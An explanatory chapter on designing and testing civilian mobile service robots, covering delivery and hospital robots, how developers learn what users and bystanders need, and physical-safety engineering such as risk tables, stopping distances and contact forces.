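# Designing and testing mobile robots that serve the people around them

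## Which robots are these, and what would it mean for them to serve people's needs?

A mobile robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them with some independence. This section is about those in civilian use outside factories: vacuum cleaners in flats, carriers in hospital corridors, delivery robots on pavements, and lately human-shaped machines that companies sell to households. Standards bodies call them service robots. ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots* gives ISO's definition of a service robot as one in personal or professional use "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment".

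That definition leaves open who the task has to be useful to. A delivery robot is useful to the person who ordered dinner, but people who ordered nothing also have to share the pavement with it. Alignment is the fit between what a robot does and what the people it affects need and intend, and those people usually outnumber the ones who bought it.

### The machines and who watches them

Most service robots clean floors or mow lawns in private homes, and nobody supervises them closely. The owner sets a schedule or presses a button, leaves the room, and finds out later if the robot got stuck under the sofa.

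Hospital delivery robots do more varied work. One of them is Moxi, whose maker was bought in January 2026 by Serve Robotics, an American delivery-robot company. The company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for 2025, describes Moxi delivering medicines, laboratory samples and light supplies. The robot takes lifts, gets through secured doors with a badge reader and enters patient care areas. The company describes it as autonomous within the hospital, where it works among clinical staff who are mostly focused on their patients.

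People supervise delivery robots from a distance. Serve had more than 2,000 robots on pavements at the end of 2025. Its remote supervisors watch the fleet by video and help at road crossings or when a robot cannot get through. If that fails, a member of staff fetches the robot. At Starship Technologies, which operates in eight countries, the system notifies a remote assistant whenever a robot stops for any reason, and the assistant can take over the driving. The amount of remote driving has changed a great deal. In January 2018 Starship's robots could cross a road unaided only half the time, and the company employed 100 remote operators, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018). Starship now claims "over 99% autonomy", but does not say whether this is a share of distance, time or journeys. A competitor, Coco Robotics, relied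 on remote drivers for longer. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported the launch of a model that the company says runs without them.

Guide robots and cleaning robots work in shops, hotels, stations and museums. A floor scrubber normally has cleaning staff somewhere in the building. A telepresence robot carries a camera and screen so that someone elsewhere can look around and talk. That user also supervises the robot, but sees the place only through it.

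Finally, humanoids have the widest gap between how independent they look and how independent they are. Many still depend on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely for all or part of a task. In a private home, this means a stranger can see into the living room. The federation's statistics include robots ranging from fully teleoperated to fully autonomous, so readers can learn very little from its sales figures about who is in control.

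### How many there are

The International Federation of Robotics published its latest sales figures on 30 September 2026, and LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reproduces the announcement in full. Suppliers sold about 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, and almost 250,000 professional service robots, 24% more. Of the professional robots, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, mostly guides, information points and telepresence robots, ranked second and cleaning robots third. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which the federation defines as at least 140 cm tall.

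The federation cautions that these numbers are sample data from 238 suppliers and are not projected to the whole industry. The sample changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. If 34.2 million is a rise of 37%, sales in 2024 were about 25 million. But the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put 2024 sales at 20.1 million, so comparing the two reports would give growth of 70%. For transport robots, the same comparison understates growth. The earlier edition, which drew on 294 suppliers and is summarised in the International Federation of Robotics' *Service robots see global growth boom*, gave a 2024 figure of 102,900. Compared with that, the 2025 figure is a rise of 14%, while the new report gives 21%.

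The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the humanoid count can include machines without legs but leaves out military and consumer humanoids, so it contains no household ones. The announcement describes the 7,000 as intended for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. But the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate data for training AI models. These statements are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to assume that fewer than 7,000 are doing a job.

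Sales are also a poor guide to how many people meet a robot. Consumer robots outsell professional ones by more than a hundred to one, but only one household and its guests meet a given robot vacuum cleaner, while Starship says its fleet crosses more than 125,000 roads a day. Most transport robots don't travel on pavements, though. In its 2025 edition, the federation named indoor spaces without public traffic as the main setting for that class. Robots for care at home are often mentioned in discussions of ageing populations, but they accounted for just 536 recorded sales in 2024.

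### How such a robot works

Underneath the differences in shape, these machines run much the same loop many times a second.

A Starship robot first senses its surroundings with twelve cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing how long a pulse takes to bounce back. From these readings, the software estimates where the robot is and what is around it. Starship combines camera images with satellite positioning and claims to locate the robot to the nearest inch. It also claims that the robot can detect objects up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) away and work out whether they are moving and how fast. The estimate leaves out a child hidden behind a parked van, and it can quickly go out of date, for example when someone standing still at a bus stop steps forward.

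Next comes the planner, the software that chooses the robot's next movement. A common design gives it a cost function, a formula that scores each possible action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose (the numbers are only an illustration) that a robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement. It can squeeze past, which takes 5 seconds, or pull in by the wall and wait, which takes 30. Let the cost be

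*C* = *t* + *w* × *n*

where *t* is the time in seconds, *n* is the number of people the robot passes closer than half a metre, and *w* is the penalty for each of them. Squeezing past costs 5 + *w* and waiting costs 30, so the robot waits only if *w* is greater than 25. A developer who picks *w* = 10 has decided that crowding a stranger is worth ten seconds of lateness, whether or not anyone on the team thought of it as a decision. A developer who leaves the term out has set it to zero.

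Motors then carry out the chosen movement, the sensors pick up the result, and the loop begins again.

Alongside this loop, a well-designed robot has a safety layer that slows or stops the machine whatever the planner commands. Because the rest of the loop can be wrong, this layer is kept simple, and engineers can check it separately. Serve's annual report lists both autonomous collision avoidance and fail-safe mechanical braking. Collision avoidance depends on the software detecting the person. A fail-safe brake, in the usual engineering sense, closes by itself when power or control is lost, so it does not depend on the software perceiving the street correctly. It puts the robot in a safe state, the condition it should enter when something fails. For a 38 kg machine at walking pace, this normally means standing still. Published safety standards for such machines include ISO 13482. Standing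 still is not safe everywhere, though. A robot that stops in the middle of a crossing, or across the only clear strip of a pavement, becomes an obstacle to other people.

### Three tests of alignment

A robot should do no harm, be considerate to the people nearby, and do what its user meant. It can fail people on any of these, so it helps to consider them separately.

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a meal due at seven. It meets a woman in a wheelchair coming the other way on a narrow pavement. As its program requires, it slows and stops in front of her, leaving her no room to pass. Reversing is awkward for her, so she bumps down off the kerb and goes round the robot in the road. The robot sets off again and arrives at two minutes to seven. It has touched nobody, and the company logs the trip as successful.

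The log is misleading about harm, because a drop off a kerb can tip a wheelchair and the road has cars in it. If she was unhurt, this was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a company that counts only collisions will never learn of it. The robot plainly failed to be considerate, and would have failed even with a gentle ramp at that spot and an empty road, because she had to leave the one strip set aside for people on foot and in wheelchairs so that the robot could stay on it. Whether it did what the customer intended is harder to judge. Dinner arrived by seven, as the customer literally asked, but hardly anyone who asks for that means it should happen regardless of the effect on people along the way, and a human courier would know this without being told.

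These failures can occur separately. The same robot could wait courteously by the wall and let her pass, then take the meal to the wrong building. It would have caused no harm and shown no rudeness, but the customer would have no dinner. Or it could behave impeccably until its brakes failed on a slope.

The second test is needed because some users don't intend consideration for others, or don't while they are busy, so the third test doesn't always cover it. *Harm* could be widened to include rudeness, but that would blur the test that is easiest to check. Engineers can measure the force of an impact and set a limit on it, but they have no comparable number for making someone feel in the way.

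The wheelchair case is a composite of things people have reported. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, John Roberts, a Chicago resident petitioning to suspend the robots there, says people frequently have to step into the street, and a councillor in Glendale, California, describes seeing a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person. Roberts is a campaigner, and how often this happens is disputed. In Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge told WSOC-TV's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that he only occasionally hears from someone who was "treated brusquely". Few complaints may mean that incidents are rare, or that people step aside and say nothing. The field study *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) found that pedestrians on crowded city streets consistently and passively made way.

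### Users, bystanders and operators

Users, operators and bystanders can judge the same robot's behaviour differently. The user gives the robot tasks or receives its service. The operator is the organisation or person responsible for running it, on site or remotely. A bystander, sometimes called an "incidentally co-present person" in research papers, encounters the robot without having chosen to use it. In the example, the customer is the user, the delivery company is the operator and the woman in the wheelchair is a bystander.

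People move between these roles. The customer becomes a bystander when she goes out for a walk. In a hospital, the nurse who sends for a medicine is the user, and a patient walking along the corridor with a drip stand is a bystander, though he may also be waiting for that medicine. Restaurant staff who load meals into a delivery robot fit none of the roles neatly, since they work with the machine every day but haven't ordered anything. Staff in *Hello, I'm Delivering* said they felt more comfortable dealing with the robots than with the human drivers sent by the delivery apps, so restaurant staff may welcome a robot that annoys people on the street.

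People's interests can conflict even when everyone behaves reasonably. *NarraGuide* (2025) tested a robot that let people explore a museum remotely. Seven participants liked meeting visitors through it, but another found the visitors "annoying" when they blocked his view of an exhibit. The visitors had also come to see the exhibits, and a robot that served this user perfectly would have edged them aside.

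An operator's interests can conflict with a bystander's in the same way. Starship's robots sound a loud siren if somebody tries to pick them up, which is sensible protection against theft. But bystanders also pick robots up to help. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, who described passers-by in Tallinn freeing delivery robots stuck in the snow. These people were doing unpaid work for the operator, and it would be unfair if an alarm went off at them because it could not distinguish rescue from theft. Privacy involves a similar trade-off. Starship blurs the video that its remote assistants see and sends it at low resolution, which hides the faces of people on the pavement but presumably removes some of the detail that would help the assistants steer around them.

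Bystanders have less say over a robot than its users or operators do. A user can cancel an order or leave a bad review, and an operator can rewrite the software. When delivery robots first appeared in Glendale, even the city's councillors did not know which company had supplied them.

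## How do developers find out what people need from a robot?

Bystanders seldom write to the company that runs a robot, so developers have to seek them out to learn what they need. Users are easier to reach, but they often ask for a feature when developers need to know the problem behind it. Developers mostly rely on five methods: observing the place, interviewing people, designing with them, translating their values into technical choices, and testing a robot that a hidden person controls. No single method is enough, because people can't report everything they do, and watching them doesn't explain why they do it.

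### Watching and asking

An observer picks a site, maps the routes and busy hours, records what people do around the robot, and then stops some of them to ask about it. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, the researchers spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking beside commercial delivery robots, which let them see near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps. They chose districts where robots had been running for more than a year, so that novelty would affect people's reactions less. In the busier district, the robots were roughly knee-high, and few people looked down. When somebody was in the way, the robot sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass, and it rarely moved aside.

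Observers can't see people who already take another street to avoid the robots. They also can't tell whether a person who steps aside is annoyed, polite or thinking about something else.

Developers can learn some of what people need through interviews. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities by video for 60 to 80 minutes each. They showed a film and pictures of delivery robots, asked about eight features such as size, speed and way of passing, and then asked how narrow pavements, slopes, crowds and weather would change the answers. Ten interviewees worried about having to back up, change route or leave the pavement. One said his wheelchair would sink into wet grass. Three raised a problem that an engineer could easily have missed. They said that a robot that stops to let them pass may stop exactly where their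 wheelchair is heading, and that steering a manual chair around it takes effort.

People don't always do what they say they will. One interviewee said he might knock over a robot that was in his way, but nobody knows whether he would. Two of the eight roboticists in the same project warned about this and wanted to see how people with disabilities behave around real robots.

### Designing with the people affected

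In participatory design, the people affected help to shape the robot. For *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) ran workshops for three hours a week over 14 weeks. The 22 unpaid participants included eight healthcare workers, two residents of a rehabilitation facility, and programmers, artists and makers. They formed three teams, which designed robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and the rehabilitation facility. In the first week clinicians answered questions about their work, and in the second the participants used 3D-printed miniature rooms to talk through a working day. They then drew storyboards showing 19 possible roles for a robot, made seven cardboard models, and finished with one full-size model per team.

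The teams changed several decisions during the project. The emergency team had considered a robot that checks patients in, but after a doctor said what would be most useful, it chose one that delivers supplies. The rehabilitation team saw from its full-size model that the storage was too small, and made the drawer bigger. The sleep team swapped two drawers so that technicians wouldn't have to stoop. A sketch would not have shown that a drawer was too low. However, the head of sleep medicine spoke for the technicians, and nobody on the list of participants is identified as one. The project ended with a public showcase, so the models have not yet saved anyone work on a ward.

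*Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshop sessions in Brussels in October 2024, where 40 participants considered what robots could do for a city. They defined problems in mobility, well-being, environment, infrastructure and governance, widened the range of possible solutions, and built six cardboard prototypes, including a help-desk assistant that would translate for residents and explain their rights. During prototyping, they paid attention to adjustable height, so that people could use a machine at eye level. When they watched demonstrations, they found quick movements unpredictable and trusted the robot less as a result, which is a reason to limit acceleration even where a fast robot would be physically safe.

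The workshops produced principles and recommendations but didn't change any working robot. Some of the concepts already existed, and others broke the participants' own principles. Perhaps the most useful result was that some of the problems didn't call for a robot, which a company is unlikely to hear when it invites people to help design its robot.

The two projects also differ on how to choose participants. Van der Schoor and colleagues recommend consulting more homogeneous groups one at a time, while Bai and colleagues deliberately mixed professions and patients so that they would learn from each other. Neither team compared the two approaches. Mixed groups probably expose conflicts sooner, but a patient may find it harder to contradict a doctor in the same group.

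### Tracing a value into a design

In value-sensitive design, developers start by identifying the values at stake and the people who hold them. They then check what those people mean by each value and trace it to the technical features that support or obstruct it. *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) illustrates the first step with a robotic wall that changes the shape of a room. Twenty people with experience in architecture or design sketched scenarios in four workshops, and the researchers identified eleven values underlying those scenarios.

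Han and colleagues ran four workshops that each paired a disabled person with a roboticist. In one, Adrianne (a pseudonym), who uses a power wheelchair and has limited use of her hands, wanted a robot to fetch groceries. With a human helper, she could get five items in about 20 minutes. Michael, who runs a robotics start-up, admitted that a robot wouldn't match this. Adrianne replied that it could take three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people and wanted to manage without them. Her desire for autonomy changes the specification. A robot that takes an hour to fetch five items would be acceptable, but one that finishes in 25 minutes and calls a shop assistant whenever it drops a tin would not. The pair produced only a drawing, so they didn't test how Adrianne would feel after an hour in the shop.

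A team can also start from a ready-made list. Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, propose combining engineering with the social sciences under four objectives:

- improve people's quality of life, especially in marginalised communities;
- anticipate and reduce unintended harm;
- enable robots to adapt to people's desires and needs;
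- respect human autonomy and agency.

Few people would object to these principles, but it is less clear whether they can settle an engineering choice. For example, the delivery robot and the woman in the wheelchair might meet on a pavement too narrow for both. The robot could ask her to move, stop where it is, or back up to a wider place. Concern for quality of life counts against asking her to move, and against stopping if the robot would still block her. To avoid unintended harm when reversing, the robot needs rear sensors to detect anyone walking behind it. Adapting to people's needs might mean recognising wheelchairs and giving them more room, but people whose mobility aids the software missed would then get less room, so it would be safer to yield to everybody. Respect for autonomy suggests adding a button or voice command that sends the robot out of the way, which several of Han's interviewees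 wanted.

The team can use the objectives to rule out one option and decide what to investigate, but not to determine how much room is enough or which objective takes priority when two conflict. The customer waiting for the delivery may be disabled too. Four-fifths of Han's interviewees were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so quality of life matters for both customers and bystanders. Dana and colleagues accept that such human measures are hard to quantify. Their ten design questions are more practical, and include whether the team has talked to bystanders before deployment, when it will revise the design, and whether it has a plan to act on feedback.

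### Trials with a hidden operator

Developers can test a robot with the public before its software is ready by having a hidden person drive it, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz trial. They build a machine that moves, train operators to follow agreed rules, and let people respond to what looks like an independent robot. A colleague then interviews those who are willing.

In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) used two motorised rubbish bins in a New York plaza. They analysed 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. The robots' operators had to avoid tables and passers-by, and could not accelerate towards someone at close range. They could offer the bin when it seemed welcome, such as to someone finishing a burger. Besides having opinions about the robots, people wanted to know about the deployment, and knowing would have changed how they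 treated the robots.

The largest design change came before the trial. The researchers had proposed robotic chairs that invite people to sit, but moving chairs might have been hazardous. The plaza's owner suggested robotic bins instead, because visitors left rubbish on the tables even when a bin was close by. Bins also required no physical contact and would help the cleaners without replacing them.

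This method makes the robot seem more capable than it is, because the operator supplies human judgement. *SSUP-HRI* (2024), which describes data from the same plaza, treats the operators' decisions as part of the study. The operators kept the robots in sight for safety, and hid their controllers or wore sunglasses so that people wouldn't notice where they were looking. A product would need software that can recognise when someone is on the last bite of a burger, and a successful trial is no evidence that such software can be built. Developers should therefore record which cues the operators used.

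What developers learn also depends on whom they interview. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), one operator drove a robot to a spot where it appeared to need help, while another listened to passers-by over a video call and chose phrases for its screen. The researchers interviewed people after successful encounters, so the interviews can't show why others walked past. Such trials are also usually short. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 hours in the field across two summers and notes that few long-term studies exist in shared public spaces.

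### From an answer to a requirement

Whatever method developers use, they eventually need a rule that a machine can follow. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, tried to turn people's opinions directly into a program. Its members asked eight people online how a robot carrying mail should share a lift. The person it met could be empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, and could be inside the lift or waiting for it. The mail could be urgent or not. For each of the 12 resulting scenarios, respondents ranked four behaviours: yield, do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain the errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

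The researchers used the rankings to train a learning algorithm, which tried out behaviours and received the largest reward for the one respondents found most appropriate. They then programmed a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, to recognise the scenario and respond accordingly. The robot starts a conversation if the mail is urgent and otherwise yields. Doing nothing was the least acceptable choice when the mail was urgent.

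The consultation shaped the robot's behaviour unusually directly, but its scope was narrow. It was a pilot study with eight people, who were imagining the encounter and had only four behaviours to rank. A wheelchair user might have wanted the robot to wait well away from the doors, which wasn't on the list.

Some needs require measurements as well as rankings. For example, much of what Han's interviewees said can be summed up as "do not make me step aside". To test whether a robot meets this request, a team needs a minimum free width, a rule for yielding and a pass mark. The figures below are illustrative, and a real team would measure the mobility aids people use locally and check the accessibility rules.

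If the pavement is *W* metres wide, the robot *r* metres wide, and the gap between robot and wall *g*, the width left for the person is

*F* = *W* − *r* − *g*

Suppose a wheelchair user needs 1.2 m to pass a robot without slowing down. If the robot is 0.55 m wide, like those in one Seoul district, and keeps 0.1 m from the wall, the pavement must be at least 1.85 m wide. On a 1.6 m pavement, the robot leaves only 0.95 m.

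The yielding rule follows from this. Wherever *F* is below 1.2 m, the robot must be out of the narrow stretch before the person reaches it. If it is already inside, it has to back up to the last wide place, and start early enough. Say it reverses at 0.5 m/s, takes 2 seconds to tuck itself in, and should be out of the way while the person, moving at 1.2 m/s, is still 3 m off. If the wide place is *b* metres behind the robot, the person's distance when it starts must be at least

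*D* = 1.2 × (*b* / 0.5 + 2) + 3 − *b*

This gives 11 m for *b* = 4 and 19.4 m for *b* = 10. If the robot can reliably detect people only up to 15 m away, it shouldn't go more than about 7 m past a wide place. The request therefore limits which pavements the robot may use.

To set the pass mark, the team has to define failure as something visible on video: the person leaves the pavement, backs up, or stops for more than two seconds. It might then require 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in a hundred fails. That takes about 300 encounters with no failures, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. If one encounter fails, the team needs more than 470 in total. The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the robot will have later.

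If only three of the 300 people use wheelchairs, the team can learn almost nothing about wheelchair users from the overall result, so it has to apply the pass mark to them separately. Even then, someone can get past this robot without slowing down and still feel crowded by it.

### Whose needs count

Robot speech can help one group and hurt another. Nine of Han's interviewees wanted robots to announce when they were turning, changing speed or approaching. The Seoul robots did speak, but they asked people to get out of the way. A developer who responded to the interviewees by just adding a voice could make the problem worse.

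People also want incompatible things. In another of Han's workshops, a cane user called Lily wanted a cargo robot with adjustable height, because bending or stretching could make her lose her balance. Bella, a researcher, worried that a robot that changed shape might frighten older people. Lily accepted that it might but kept the feature. That seems right, since she couldn't use the robot without it. Moving more slowly might make the robot less frightening, but no older person was at the workshop to say whether it would.

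Developers would often make the wrong choice if they ranked needs by how many people have them. An engineer told Han and colleagues that her company prioritized features with high impact and low effort, and that accessibility loses out when impact means the number of people affected. Developers would do better to require every design to be accessible, then let the majority decide among the designs that meet that requirement.

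Consultation also leaves people out. Half of the participants in the first Brussels workshop, "Citizen Needs in the Smart City", were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities, so nobody took part simply as a resident. Bai's participants contributed up to 42 unpaid hours, which few people with two jobs could do. Han's interviewees with disabilities were 32.5 years old on average, although many people who use walking aids are much older. Van der Schoor and colleagues point out that designers also rarely consult the people who extract the raw materials and handle the waste, and can do little to protect them.

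### Judging a robot before living with it

People may be unable to judge a robot they have never lived with, and there is decent evidence for this. Bai's participants noticed the size of the drawer only when they assembled the larger model, and Han's interviewees were responding to films and pictures. Dana and colleagues conjecture that every robot system has unintended consequences that developers may not fully discover until after deployment.

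The objection is weaker for access, because wheelchair users know how wide their chairs are and what happens when they leave the kerb. All of Han's interviewees worried about robots at dropped kerbs, the ramps that wheelchair users need to cross a road. By then a robot had stopped on one and blocked a wheelchair user's way, and the company briefly withdrew the robot after she wrote about it online. People are probably much worse at predicting whether a recorded voice will still seem polite after a month.

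Dana and colleagues propose that developers keep consulting people while the robot is in use, and plan for redesign from the start. Developers can then watch what people do as well as ask them, and a robot may learn an individual's preferences from corrections. However, bystanders in a trial are exposed to whatever the designers got wrong, and some mistakes are expensive to fix by then. A company can replace a recorded phrase overnight, but it can't make a finished robot ten centimetres narrower. Developers therefore have to settle widths, heights and escape routes with the people affected before a trial, but can leave voices, speeds and waiting times open until they have seen people meet the robot.

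## How is a robot kept from physically hurting people?

Before developers let people try a robot, they need good reason to think it won't injure anyone. Safety can conflict with what people asked for. For example, a narrower robot leaves more room on a pavement but tips over more easily.

### Assessing the risk

The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, sets out the same four steps for most hazards: designing the robot to eliminate the hazard or keep it small, adding protective functions, telling people about any hazard that remains, and checking that these measures work. A hazard is anything about the robot or its use that could cause harm, and its risk combines how likely and how severe that harm is.

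Before any of that, the team has to define the robot's operating conditions, such as the places, surfaces and crowds it is designed to handle. For example, a 50 kg robot that carries supplies around a hospital at up to 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walking pace, will meet ramps, lifts, freshly mopped floors, patients with walking frames and visitors' toddlers. The team can decide that the robot isn't for wet floors, but then it needs a more reliable way to keep the robot off them than a warning in the manual.

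Next, the team lists the hazards, and past accidents are a good place to start. In January 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and firefighters had to free her. In July 2016 a security robot made by Knightscope, weighing about 136 kg, was involved in an accident with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His parents said it knocked him down, kept going and ran over his foot. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its path, and that it stopped before he fell. On the parents' account, the robot failed to detect a small child or to stop for him, while on the company's, it worked as designed but the design didn't allow for the way toddlers move. A team that considered only adults walking upright in straight lines would have missed both hazards.

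Nobody can estimate an injury rate from cases like these, because journalists report the strange accidents and seldom hear about minor injuries such as bruised ankles. A rate would also require knowing how many hours robots spend near people.

The team then rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. When developers work out how reliable a protective function must be, ISO has them also consider whether the person could avoid the harm. A nurse may be able to step aside quickly, but a patient with a walking frame can't, so the team should rate the hazard for the patient. Part of the result for the hospital robot might look like this, with illustrative ratings from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

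| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Design | Protective function | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits someone at a blind corner | 3 | 3 | Lower top speed, rounded and padded body | Automatic braking when something is too close | Light and sound before corners |
| Loaded robot tips over on a ramp | 4 | 1 | Wide base, batteries near the floor | Load sensor that prevents driving when overloaded | Weight limit on the drawer |
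| Drawer traps fingers | 2 | 3 | Weak drawer motor | Drawer reverses when it meets resistance | Symbol beside the drawer |
| Patient leans on the robot and it drives off | 3 | 2 | No ledge at hand height | Wheels stay locked while something pushes on the body | Briefing for ward staff |

Teams often rank hazards by multiplying their severity and likelihood ratings, but this can put a deadly hazard below a less serious one. The tip-over scores 4 and the trapped fingers score 6, even though a loaded robot could kill a frail patient by falling on her. It is safer to require action on any hazard that could kill or disable someone, however unlikely it seems.

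Safe physical design comes first because it depends least on other things working. A low centre of gravity helps keep a robot from tipping over even after its software has crashed, whereas automatic braking needs working sensors and brakes. Warnings only help if people read and remember them, and bystanders have never seen the manual, so a "keep clear" sticker protects very few people from a robot's sharp corners.

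Protective measures can also create hazards. Foam padding may burn or soak up infected fluids, and a chime that warns people at corners will wake patients at night. The team therefore has to recheck its list of hazards after each change. It then tests the robot under the worst conditions in which it allows the robot to operate, such as carrying a full load on the steepest ramp when the floor is freshly mopped.

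### Psychological and social hazards

BS 8611, a guide that the British standards body BSI first published in 2016, applies the same procedure to harms other than physical injury. What the guide calls "ethical harms" include stress, embarrassment, deception, and damage to psychological well-being, society and the environment. Because BS 8611 is guidance, it doesn't set criteria that a robot must pass.

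Suppose the hospital robot has a face and a friendly voice. A confused patient tells it that she feels ill, it replies pleasantly, and she waits for help that nobody has called. The team should remove the face and the small talk, since the robot can deliver blood samples without them. This would be better than briefing patients about what the robot can do or adding a button that calls a nurse. Crowding and rudeness are milder harms of this sort, and depend mostly on how the robot moves among people.

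Some psychological hazards lead to physical ones. People overestimate robots that look like them and sometimes become less careful as a result, according to Aaron Prather in t3n's German article *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* ("Why humanoid robots need their own safety rules"). Prather chairs a study group on humanoids at IEEE, the engineers' association. The group recommends that standards include measures of "emotional safety" and that a robot's appearance match its abilities.

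China's industry ministry wants to go further and make some such rules compulsory. Its proposal would bar humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence, require users to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and let them turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026). The off switch seems the weakest of these measures, because someone who has become dependent on a robot is unlikely to press it. A developer can easily leave the personality out of a hospital carrier, but the design-first approach is harder to apply to companion robots, because their personality is what the company sells.

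### Stopping in time

For the blind corner, the team needs to know how much room the robot takes to stop. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a reaction time *t* to detect someone and apply the brakes, and then slows at a steady rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A robot's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is its deceleration. The first term is the distance it covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With *v* = 1.5 m/s, *t* = 0.3 s and *a* = 1.5 m/s², the total is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 m. At half the speed, it is 0.41 m, about a third as much, because the first term halves and the braking term falls to a quarter.

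That is enough room only if the person stands still. The robot takes *t* + *v*/*a* seconds to stop, or 1.3 s at the higher speed, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 1.8 m in that time. So the robot has to start reacting when the person is about 3.0 m away.

| | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 1.20 m | 0.41 m |
| Time to stop | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Gap needed when a person approaches at 1.4 m/s | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
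| Energy of a 50 kg robot before braking | 56 J | 14 J |

The last row shows the kinetic energy, ½*mv*², that the robot would have in a collision if it didn't brake at all. Halving the speed cuts this energy to a quarter, so a lower speed helps even when every sensor fails, but it also makes deliveries slower.

These figures assume a level floor with good grip. When the robot drives down a ramp that falls 5 cm per metre, gravity reduces its braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The stopping distance at 1.5 m/s becomes 1.56 m, and the gap for an approaching person grows to about 4.1 m. A wet floor can be worse. The team should measure braking on the floors the robot will use, with its heaviest load. An annex to ISO's draft gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance.

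The calculation also limits the robot's speed at blind corners. If the robot can detect people only 1 m ahead and someone may be walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, it must travel no faster than about 0.4 m/s to stop before they touch. This limit leaves no margin and doesn't allow for a running child. A robot that takes blind corners at full speed relies on people to get out of its way, however good its sensors are.

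### When contact happens

People will still touch the robot. Someone may back into it while talking, and a robot that hands things over has to come within reach, so developers also limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze.

A simple model treats the contact as a spring. If a robot of mass *M* hits a person of mass *m*, the peak force is

*F* = *v* × √(*μ* × *k*), where *μ* = *Mm* / (*M* + *m*)

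and *k* is the stiffness of whatever the collision compresses. Suppose the 50 kg robot runs into the shin of someone who weighs 75 kg, at 0.75 m/s. Then *μ* is 30 kg. With a hard shell and a stiffness of 60,000 N/m (again an illustrative figure), the force is about 1,000 N, roughly the weight of a 100 kg man. A soft cover that brings the stiffness down to 5,000 N/m reduces it to about 290 N. The cover has to compress by nearly 6 cm to do this, though, and at 1.5 m/s both the force and the compression double. A thin layer of foam would bottom out, and the hard shell behind it would do the rest.

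How much force is acceptable depends on which part of the body the robot hits or presses. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid warehouse robot called Digit. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told t3n that a blow to the throat could seriously injure someone with only a fraction of the force the robot needs to carry a 22 kg load. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets separate limits for different parts of the body. ISO based the limits largely on the point at which contact begins to hurt, and for most parts it allows more force in a brief bump than in a lasting squeeze.

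Those limits are for adults at work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026 on what service and industrial robots have in common, describes service robotics as usable with people of any age or ability. A force that makes a warehouse worker wince might break the wrist of someone with brittle bones. Developers of household and hospital robots should therefore stay well below the industrial limits.

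A robot needs separate safeguards against squeezing people, because someone caught between it and a wall can't move away and its motors may keep pushing. The robot has to detect the contact and release the person. If it has lost power, people nearby have to be able to move it, which is difficult when fail-safe brakes have locked the wheels. A robot with such brakes needs a manual release that someone unfamiliar with it can find quickly.

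A single cover can both absorb shock and detect contact. In October 2025, ISO registered a proposal for a test of such covers (ISO, 2025). Developers now mostly have to test covers in their own way, so an agreed test would let them compare one cover with another.

### Keeping the safety layer separate

Automatic braking has to work even if the rest of the robot fails, so the safety layer responsible for it usually has its own sensors and its own small controller with direct access to the brakes. The main sensor is often a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the area ahead at about shin height. The controller reads the speed from the wheels, looks up the gap needed at that speed, and brakes if the scanner detects anything nearer. The planner can make the robot go more slowly than this check requires, but it can't switch the check off.

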